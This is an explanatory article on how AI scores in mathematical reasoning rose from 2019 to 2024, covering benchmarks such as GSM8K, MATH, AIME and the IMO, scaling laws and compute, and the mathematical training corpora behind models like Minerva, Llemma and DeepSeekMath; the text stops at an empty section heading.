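# AI progress in mathematical reasoning from 2019 to 2024 and its causes

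## What was tested and how scores rose from 2019 to 2024

In artificial intelligence (AI), mathematical reasoning is the ability of a program to take a mathematical problem in words or symbols and work out an answer or a proof. Computers have always been good at calculation, and algebra software has solved equations for decades by following rules that programmers wrote. Neural networks instead learn mathematics from examples, and until recently they learned little of it.

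In 2019, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on more than a hundred million school exercises, then gave it 40 questions from real exams for British sixteen-year-olds (*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*). It got 14 right, roughly the level of a grade E student. In 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its programs had reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading world contest for school pupils (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*). That September, OpenAI presented a model, o1, that solved about three quarters of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American olympiad (*Learning to reason with LLMs*).

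### What a language model is

Most of the systems behind this rise are language models, neural networks that take a stretch of text and compute how likely each possible next piece is. These pieces, called tokens, can be short words, fragments of longer ones, digits or symbols. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes the solution to an equation the same way it writes any other text, and this makes mathematics awkward. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the models of the time had no way to correct their earlier mistakes, and that a solution that went wrong early rarely recovered.

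What a model can do depends on its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The best network of Saxton and colleagues had 30 million. Minerva, the Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), had 540 billion in its largest version. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is

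C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. To make the largest Minerva, Google took an existing model and trained it on a further 26 billion tokens, most of them from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. By the rule, this extra training alone took about 8 × 10²² operations.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, write the goal as maximising the sum of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the whole text, which means giving a high probability to each token that actually came next, given the ones before it. This goal is not specific to mathematics. In post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, developers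 may give the model worked examples to imitate, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Six tests, easiest first

Saxton and colleagues released DeepMind Mathematics, a set of exercises, in April 2019. A program generates the exercises from templates, in 56 types that follow a national school curriculum up to age 16, with some additions. One exercise is to solve −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372 for r (the answer is 4). An answer is marked correct only if it matches the key character for character. One group of test questions stays within the range of the training examples, and another goes beyond it with bigger numbers, longer sums or more chained steps.

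The best network in that paper was a Transformer, the design that later language models also use. It scored 90 percent or more on adding and subtracting several numbers, but only around 50 percent when an exercise mixed all four operations with brackets. It answered 6 when asked to add seven ones. One trained copy answered 68 to "Calculate 17 \* 4." but 69 when the full stop was removed. These examples strongly support the conclusion of Saxton and colleagues that the networks had learned fairly shallow tricks rather than any real procedure for calculation.

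Exercises generated from templates can be solved with tricks of this kind, so for GSM8K (October 2021) OpenAI paid people to write 8,500 word problems that were as varied as possible. About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person eats 6. Only the final number counts towards the score.

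Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the GSM8K problems are broken, so a flawless solver would score a little under 100 percent. One of the three problems they print as examples seems to be broken. Guests at a party drink 9 + 8 + 5 cans of soda out of 36, which leaves 14, but the official solution adds an extra 3 to the cans drunk and gets 11. OpenAI also gave part of the test to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60 percent.

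*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much harder test. MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts 1,324 test problems at level 5 and often reports scores on those alone. A typical MATH problem requires an idea as well as a calculation. For example, suppose Tom has three identical yellow marbles plus one red, one green and one blue. How many different pairs can he pick? There is one pair with two yellow marbles and six pairs with different colours, so the answer is seven. The model must put its final answer in a box, and a script checks only that answer, not the reasoning, against the key, treating equivalent notations such as 0.5 and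 1/2 as the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested people on MATH. Six university students had one hour to solve 20 randomly chosen test problems by hand. A student who dislikes mathematics solved 8, one who was ambivalent about it solved 13, and two who like it solved 14 and 15. A student who had reached the USA Mathematical Olympiad several times solved 18. A three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad also solved 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic errors. These scores give only a rough sense of the difficulty, because a standard 95 percent confidence interval for 18 out of 20 runs from about 70 to 97 percent, and six university students don't represent people in general.

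The hardest MATH problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is also used as a separate test. Each exam has 15 problems, new every year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking easy. The problems themselves are hard. In the year that Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, took the exam, nine of the 8,586 students had perfect scores, according to an October 2026 retrospective in Mint.

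International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems are harder than AIME problems, rating between 7 and 9 rather than between 2 and 6 on a ten-point difficulty scale that Epoch AI compiled from existing ratings. Each country sends six students, who face six problems in two sittings of four and a half hours each. Human markers read full proofs and award up to seven points per problem, 42 in total, and a correct answer without a supporting argument earns little or nothing. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the top half of contestants receive medals and about 8 percent receive gold.

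FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, goes beyond school competition problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes it as hundreds of original research-level problems in fields such as number theory and algebraic geometry. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey, reports that more than 70 mathematicians helped build it. The survey also reports that, around the time of a disputed result for OpenAI's o3 model, it became known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all of its problems and solutions. FrontierMath returns to grading final answers, and its designers chose problems whose answers are hard to guess.

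Of the six tests, only the IMO grades proofs. On the other five, a program can get full credit for a right answer reached through bad reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues noted some such solutions in their own data.

### The scores and their conditions

A score on any of these tests depends heavily on what the system is allowed to do before it answers. Some systems use tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code. Some use majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common final answer. Others generate many solutions and use a second model, called a verifier, to pick one.

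Tools and voting can raise a score as much as years of progress. Hugging Face hosts a copy of an old public leaderboard for MATH, which is a second-hand source but marks which results used them. Among its entries for 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 42.5 percent without tools or voting. A version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 69.7 percent. When that version also checked its answers with code and voted over 16 attempts, it scored 84.3 percent, nearly double the score without tools or voting.

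The 2024 IMO result needs a similar caveat. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems for 28 points, one point short of gold, as McKay noted in *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad*. But they had unlimited time, as the journalist Scott Nover reported, and they worked in specialist formal languages instead of ordinary English.

The table gives leading scores from 2019 to the end of 2024 with their conditions.

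| Date | Test | System | Score | Tools, voting or many attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | DeepMind Mathematics | Transformer, 30 million parameters | 76% within the training range, 50% beyond it | None; one answer | Saxton and colleagues |
| 2021 | MATH | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | None; one answer | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| October 2021 | GSM8K (the problems that the children took) | GPT-3 with a verifier | 55% | Calculator; best of 100 attempts | OpenAI |
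| June 2022 | GSM8K | Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 58.8% | None; one answer | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| June 2022 | GSM8K | Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 78.5% | No tools; vote over 40 attempts | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| June 2022 | MATH | Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 33.6% | None; one answer | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| June 2022 | MATH | Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 50.3% | No tools; vote over 64 attempts | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
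| 2023 | MATH | GPT-4 | 42.5% | None flagged | Hugging Face |
| 2023 | MATH | GPT-4, code version | 84.3% | Runs code; vote over 16 attempts | Hugging Face |
| July 2024 | IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points | Formal languages; no time limit | Google DeepMind |
| September 2024 | MATH | o1 | 94.8% | One answer after long written reasoning | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | AIME 2024 | o1 | 74% | One answer after long written reasoning | OpenAI |
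| September 2024 | AIME 2024 | o1 | 83% | Vote over 64 attempts | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | AIME 2024 | o1 | 93% | Best of 1,000 attempts, by a learned scoring function | OpenAI |

The fairest comparison across the MATH rows uses only single answers without tools, which scored 6.9 percent in 2021, 33.6 in 2022, 42.5 in 2023 and 94.8 in 2024. Even these scores are not fully comparable, because Hendrycks and colleagues compared the text of the answers, while Lewkowycz and colleagues used algebra software that also recognises equivalent expressions. More importantly, o1 is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps before an answer), so its single answer uses far more computation than one from Minerva.

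Still, differences in grading cannot explain a rise from 7 percent to 95 percent. Much of the gain also came very late in the period. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, scored 60.3 percent on MATH. On the AIME, it scored 12 percent according to the main text of OpenAI's announcement and 9.3 percent according to the appendix. Mint reported that the score of OpenAI's best model on the hardest competition problems rose from 23 percent in mid-2023 to 95 percent by the end of 2024.

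These tests have since lost most of their usefulness. In 2025, Epoch AI found that several models scored above 95 percent at every difficulty level up to the thirteenth AIME problem. By October 2026, according to Mint, attention had moved to problems that no human had solved.

### Compute, data and algorithms

The rise could have three causes: more compute, better data, and better algorithms. More compute means that models do more arithmetic, mostly in training but also when answering. Better data includes both more training text and text of higher quality, especially mathematical text. For mathematics, better algorithms include written-out steps, repeated attempts with a way to choose among them, reinforcement learning on checked solutions, and formal proof.

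The causes of progress are hard to separate because developers rarely change one thing at a time. In the 2021 results on MATH, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.9 percent and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored 5.2 percent, but only GPT-2 had extra training on millions of mathematics exercises, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Minerva combined a very large model with new mathematical text, written-out steps and voting. The causes also depend on each other, since whether a method helps can depend on the model's size and training text. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, yet a year later Minerva wrote out its steps on every problem.

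Algorithmic progress is also hard to separate from better data. Researchers measure it as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given score, and by convention they include gains from better data. For the largest jump in the table, OpenAI showed that o1 improved with more training and more time to think, but did not say how much of either it had used.

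## What larger models and longer pretraining contributed

Of the three causes, compute is the easiest to measure. Developers can use it to train models with more parameters or on more text, and by 2020 researchers could estimate fairly well how much either would improve a model's next-token predictions. Scores on mathematical tests were much harder to predict. A 2021 estimate of the model size needed to score 40 percent on the MATH benchmark was too high by a factor of about 10²⁴.

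### How prediction error falls

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss, the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows power laws. For model size the law is

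L ≈ (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so a loss of 2.0 falls to 1.9 and the typical probability rises to 15 percent. Ten times more compute, divided well between parameters and text, lowers the loss by about 11 percent. These gains are small but very regular, provided that model and text grow together. If only one of them grows, the returns diminish.

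OpenAI used such a law to plan GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its engineers fitted a curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law.

### The balance between parameters and text

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. For ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times more parameters but only 1.8 times more tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

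Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer. They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. With compute fixed, a larger N means a smaller D, so one penalty falls as the other rises. The loss is lowest where αA / N^α = βB / D^β. The fitted values of α and β are nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant at every compute budget. That ratio is about 20 to 1. With ten times as much compute, the best model therefore has about 3.2 times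 as many parameters and trains on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower this rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for lowering it in every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it is.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as it had used for Gopher. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and also on mathematical induction, one of 62 tasks in a second collection. These few scores are weak evidence, but they don't suggest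 that a better balance between model size and training data helped mathematics in particular.

The result shows that the number of parameters alone is a poor measure of scale. By the Chinchilla rule, a model as large as GPT-3 needed about 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times what it got. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data is of higher quality. Many developers now use far more than the rule's 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model that has trained for longer is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter.

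### Why scores follow an S-curve

As the loss falls smoothly, test scores rise unevenly. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and every step has to be right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves about 1 percent of such problems. At 90 percent per step it solves 12 percent, at 95 percent it solves 36 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 82 percent. In practice, models can sometimes recover from a mistake or guess the answer, but the pattern is similar.

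Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured this on Pythia, a family of eight open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They took 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH and had the models attempt each one many times. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It fits the formula

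−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

where C is pretraining compute and the other symbols are constants that depend on k. Against the logarithm of compute, this formula traces an S-curve. For example, take E₀ = 0 and let each tenfold increase in compute halve the left-hand side (α is then about 0.3, within the range that Schaeffer and colleagues found). A model that starts at 0.2 percent reaches 5, 22, 47, 69 and then 83 percent over the next five tenfold increases. Someone who saw only the first two scores would badly underestimate what came next.

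The curve is also unreliable for forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues could reliably predict the largest Pythia model's score only when their data included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute. For single attempts on GSM8K, their fit has E₀ at about 2, which implies a ceiling of roughly 14 percent however much compute is added. Other models have easily exceeded that, so the ceiling applies to Pythia and its training text, not to language models in general.

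### The 10³⁵ extrapolation

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH in 2021, they estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40 percent if the trend continued. They assumed that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. Their smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4 percent and their largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9 percent. The estimate is easy to reconstruct from these figures:

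- The larger model has 15 times more parameters, which is 1.18 tenfold increases (log₁₀ 15 = 1.18).
- The gain is 1.5 points, or about 1.28 points per tenfold increase.
- Going from 6.9 to 40 percent takes another 33.1 points, or about 25.9 tenfold increases.
- 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10^25.9 is about 10³⁵.

The slope was very uncertain to begin with. On a test of 5,000 problems, a gap of 1.5 points between two such low scores has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 2.4 points, assuming the scores are independent. Extrapolating from those limits gives estimates from about 10²⁵ to 10⁷⁹ parameters.

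The straight line was also the wrong shape, but an S-curve would still have overestimated the size needed. If −ln(accuracy) falls as a power of model size with no ceiling, the same two scores imply more than 10²³ parameters. The larger error was assuming that everything except size would stay the same. The GPT-2 models were all small, were trained on the same extra mathematical exercises, and answered without writing out any steps.

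A model passed 40 percent only about a year later. Lewkowycz and colleagues reported in June 2022 that the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva, which had trained on mathematical text, scored 43.4 percent when it wrote out its steps and the most common answer from 256 attempts was used. Hendrycks and colleagues had explicitly made their estimate conditional on the trend continuing, and they used it to argue that the field needed better algorithms, advice that has held up much better than the estimate.

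### General models from GPT-3 to GPT-4

The scores of early general models, those without special training in mathematics, rose slowly with size. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 on MATH, giving each eight example problems with answers but no working. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 3.0 percent and the 175-billion-parameter version scored 5.2 percent.

PaLM, which Google later trained on mathematics to make Minerva, is more informative because Lewkowycz and colleagues report scores for three sizes of the model on two tests. The scores below are from before that training.

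| PaLM version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 62 billion parameters | 33.0% | 4.4% |
| 540 billion parameters | 56.5% | 8.8% |

The same increase in size added 52 points on GSM8K and only 7 on MATH. The second step up in size added less than the first on GSM8K but more on MATH. One would expect this if the models were past the steepest part of the curve of score against size on GSM8K, the easier test, and still near the bottom on MATH. Scale alone did not produce these results, however, since the GSM8K scores depended on prompts that showed the model how to write out its steps.

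GPT-4 scored far higher in 2023, at 42.5 percent, though that figure is second-hand. In Epoch AI's own test, the June 2023 version scored 21 percent on the level 5 problems. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The central estimate is nearly 70 times what the 6 × N × D rule gives for GPT-3. Scale very probably explains part of the jump, but OpenAI kept most details of the training private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the jump came from better text and methods.

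### Compute against accuracy on MATH Level 5

Epoch AI also plotted the level 5 scores of many models against their estimated pretraining compute. Accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, with a lot of scatter.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 8% |
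| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 39% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |

Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used almost the same amount of compute and came out within five months of each other, yet scored 22, 39 and 58 percent. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 17 points, the 36-point gap between Llama 3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B would take about 130 times more compute, so something other than pretraining compute must account for it.

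The 17 points therefore include more than the effect of compute, because newer models tend to have better data and methods as well as more compute. Comparing models of the same generation from one developer removes some of these other differences. The gain is about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute from Llama 3-8B to Llama 3-70B, and about 9 from Llama 3.1-70B to Llama 3.1-405B. Both gains are well below 17, but two pairs of models are too few to establish the effect of compute, especially as the slope of an S-curve changes along the way. Formally separating the effects of compute, data and methods requires many more models and a statistical model of progress over time.

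The plot also leaves out many of the best models. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for o1, for example, so the trend excludes the systems behind the largest jump of the period.

### What other methods need from the base model

Longer reasoning, self-checking and reinforcement learning all use text the model itself produces, so they need a model that is right at least some of the time. The small models of 2021 mostly did not meet this condition. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters the entire official solution to each problem except the final answer, and it got only about 40 percent right. A model that can't finish a correct solution has little to gain from writing its own. When the largest GPT-2 wrote out its steps, its score fell from 6.9 to 5.3 percent, and the researchers suspected that early mistakes were causing errors in the later steps.

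That model was also bad at recognising its own errors. It was often close to 100 percent confident in its answers, and it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Voting also depends on the model's ability, because it works only when the right answer is the most common one. Among the Minerva models, voting added 11 points on MATH at 8 billion parameters, 16 at 62 billion and 17 at 540 billion, even though the largest model made only 64 attempts per problem and the others made 256.

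Pretraining helps reinforcement learning by raising the chance that a model solves a problem at least once, since a problem on which every attempt fails offers no success to build on. If a developer samples 16 attempts per problem and the model is right once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6 percent of problems will have a correct solution. If it is right once in ten, 81 percent will. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, as the Pythia models' pretraining compute grew, the chance of at least one success in many attempts rose more steeply than the single-attempt score.

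The base model doesn't have to be very large, though. Llama 3.1-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 22 percent on MATH Level 5 in July 2024, about the same as GPT-4 a year earlier.

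## What mathematical text contributed

Models pretrained with the same amount of compute can score very differently, and one likely reason is the text they train on. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters that scored 3.0 percent on the MATH benchmark. Training it on another 400 billion tokens of general text raised its score to only 3.2 percent. Training it instead on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text raised its score to 13.1 percent, with less than half as much extra compute.

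### Why ordinary web text has so little usable mathematics

Much of the text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 200 billion web pages, very few of which contain mathematics. Shao and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 40 billion pages, and after a long search collected 35.5 million mathematical ones, or about 1 in 1,100. They kept only the highest-ranked pages, so the true share is probably somewhat larger.

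The usual cleaning tools also damaged the formulas on those pages, as *OpenWebMath* (Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2023) explains. Web authors mostly write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting notation in which a/b becomes \frac{a}{b}. On most mathematical sites, a script called MathJax turns this notation into readable formulas when a browser opens the page. Common Crawl stores the page before the script runs, so a cleaning tool has to find the LaTeX itself. Formulas are usually written between dollar signs, but most dollar signs on the web don't mark formulas. Other sites show formulas as images and keep the LaTeX in the image's address or description, where a tool that extracts only visible text misses it.

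Several well-known datasets relied on Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which does not handle LaTeX correctly. The Pile, a large open dataset, used a tool that often discarded whole passages containing mathematics. Quality filters could then delete an entire page because its broken formulas looked like bad writing. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens for a model, could also remove notation. Hendrycks and colleagues tried T5, a Google language model, on MATH, but its tokenizer removed many LaTeX symbols and its results were not competitive.

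### Exercises instead of web pages

Hendrycks and colleagues got around the shortage in 2021 by building their own training set, AMPS (Auxiliary Mathematics Problems and Solutions), which contains 23 gigabytes of exercises. More than 100,000 come from Khan Academy, a free teaching website. These all have full solutions and range from addition to multivariable calculus. The team generated about 5 million more with 100 scripts in Mathematica, a computer algebra program. Only 37 of the scripts write out the steps.

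A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4 percent after training on AMPS and then on the MATH training problems. A GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, trained on the same problems but not on AMPS, scored 5.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that AMPS helped about as much as making the model 130 times larger.

That factor is uncertain because the two scores are too close to tell apart on a test of 5,000 problems, and a table in the same paper gives the larger model 5.6 percent. The factor is also large partly because increasing model size helped so little at this level that even a small gain from better data was equivalent to a huge increase in size.

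Real mathematical writing did not seem to help at first. When Hendrycks and colleagues added about 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from Math StackExchange, a 0.3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 6.2 to 6.0 percent. They took this as evidence that AMPS was the better training material, but a difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance. Later projects used far more such text and got much better results.

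### The same model with and without mathematical text

For Minerva, Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical and scientific writing. About 21 billion came from 1.2 million papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before a journal publishes them. The other 17.5 billion came from web pages whose code showed that they contained formulas. The researchers could recover the formulas on about 80 percent of these pages, so the training text included formulas such as E = mc² that would otherwise have been missing. Paster and colleagues suspect that Google had the advantage of copies saved after MathJax, the software that displays formulas on many web pages, had run.

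Google then created Minerva by further training PaLM, its general model, on a mix of 47.5 percent web pages, 47.5 percent papers and 5 percent general text. Because the two models have the same design and size, comparing them is the clearest test of what the mathematical text contributed.

| Parameters | Extra training tokens | MATH, PaLM | MATH, Minerva | GSM8K, PaLM | GSM8K, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
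| 8 billion | 164 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

The smallest Minerva model easily outscored the largest PaLM model on MATH, although the latter has more than 60 times as many parameters. Going from the smallest PaLM to the largest added 7 percentage points, while further training on mathematical text added 13 points at the smallest size and 25 at the largest.

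On GSM8K, the two smaller models gained 12 and 19 points, but the largest gained only 2.3, which could be chance. GSM8K problems use everyday English and very little notation, so the largest PaLM may already have learned most of what it needed from general text. But the largest model also got by far the least extra training, seeing about two thirds of the mathematical text once, while the smallest went through all of it about four times.

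Minerva trained for longer than PaLM, so the comparison does not hold compute fixed. A stricter test would also continue PaLM's training on general text for the same number of tokens. DeepSeek ran this kind of test on a much smaller model, which gained only 0.2 points from 400 billion general tokens. Similarly, Meta made Code Llama, its programming model, by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score only from 3.2 to 4.5 percent. Extra compute therefore probably explains only a small part of Minerva's gain on MATH. It is less clear how much of the gain came from intact formulas and how much from more text about mathematics.

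Broad mathematical text also helped much more than worked examples from the test's training set. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on the MATH training problems, which raised its score from 1.5 to at most 5.6 percent. The same training did not improve Minerva.

### Open corpora and an independent check

Google released neither Minerva nor its training data. In 2023, Paster and colleagues published OpenWebMath, an open alternative to the web pages in that data, with 14.7 billion tokens from 6.3 million pages. To find pages whose formulas they could not extract, they deleted the LaTeX from a large set of pages and trained a classifier to predict from the remaining words which pages had contained common LaTeX commands. The largest source in the final dataset, with 18 percent of the pages, was Stack Exchange, the network of forums that includes Math StackExchange.

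Paster and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on OpenWebMath alone and compared it with a Pythia model of the same design trained on 300 billion tokens of The Pile. The OpenWebMath model predicted the text of GSM8K and MATH problems better, despite training on a twentieth as much text. The evidence that it also solved more problems is weak. It scored 5.6 percent on the easiest algebra problems in MATH, while Pythia scored 3.9 percent, which is consistent with 10 and 7 correct answers out of 178. Pythia did better on a set of simple arithmetic word problems, scoring 21.8 percent to the OpenWebMath model's 16.7 percent.

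Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Llemma*. They combined OpenWebMath with 29 billion tokens of arXiv papers and 11 billion tokens of mathematical code to make Proof-Pile-2, a corpus of 55 billion tokens. They then continued training Code Llama on it to produce Llemma. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 4.5 to 18.0 percent and the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 12.2 to 25.0 percent. The smaller Llemma also beat the 8-billion-parameter Minerva, which scored 14.1 percent.

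Like Minerva, Llemma was trained with more compute than the model it started from. But Azerbayev and colleagues used a different base model and only public data, and still found gains of about 13 points. The benefit of mathematical text was therefore not limited to Google's model or its private web data.

### How DeepSeek found 120 billion tokens

OpenWebMath showed what mathematical pages look like, but its filters were strict and accepted only English. Shao and colleagues used it as a starting point to find many more pages in Common Crawl:

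1. They took 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath as examples of mathematics and 500,000 random pages from Common Crawl as examples of everything else.
2. They trained a classifier on these examples with fastText, a simple program that looks at words and at sequences of up to three words. It is far less capable than a language model but fast enough to score billions of pages.
3. They scored all 40 billion pages, ranked them and kept the top of the list. To decide how much to keep, they trained test models on the top 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens. In the first round they kept 40 billion.
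4. They grouped Common Crawl by website and looked for sites where the classifier had selected more than 10 percent of the pages. One was MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians.
5. People went through these sites and marked the sections with mathematical content, such as the part of MathOverflow that holds the questions.
6. The researchers added the pages that the classifier had missed in those sections to the examples, trained a new classifier and started again.

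The fourth and fifth steps matter most. A classifier mostly finds pages that resemble its examples, so repeating the search with the same ones would add little. A mathematical website also contains pages that are unusually worded, in other languages, or on other topics, which give the next classifier a wider range of examples.

After four rounds of collection, Shao and colleagues had 120 billion tokens, almost seven times the amount of web text in Minerva's data. They stopped because the third round had already found nearly 98 percent of the pages in the fourth. They also removed any passage that shared a sequence of ten words with a problem or answer from the main tests.

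### Which corpus worked best

Shao and colleagues compared the new corpus with earlier ones by training a copy of their 1.3-billion-parameter model on each for 150 billion tokens. They had to repeat the smaller corpora many times to reach that total.

| Corpus | Size in tokens | Approximate passes | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MathPile | 8.9 billion | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
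| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath corpus | 120.2 billion | 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% |

Repetition could explain some of these differences, since a model learns less from text it has already seen many times. But Shao and colleagues report that their corpus was already ahead of Proof-Pile-2 after 50 billion tokens, before much of either had been repeated, so its text was probably also better. The advantage was much larger in Chinese, which the other corpora mostly lack. On a set of Chinese school problems, the DeepSeekMath model scored 41.5 percent and the Proof-Pile-2 model 19.9 percent.

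DeepSeek then trained a larger model, DeepSeekMath-Base, for 500 billion tokens, 56 percent of them from the new corpus. It started from a 7-billion-parameter programming model that scored 12.5 percent on MATH, and this training raised the score to 36.2 percent. The largest Minerva, with 77 times as many parameters, had scored 33.6 percent. By the 6 × N × D rule, DeepSeek's extra training used about a quarter as much compute as Minerva's, not counting the earlier training of either base model.

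Minerva scored higher on other tests, with 17.6 against 15.4 percent on undergraduate science problems and 63.9 against 56.5 percent on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. A larger model may still have an advantage on problems that require broad knowledge.

### Research papers and code

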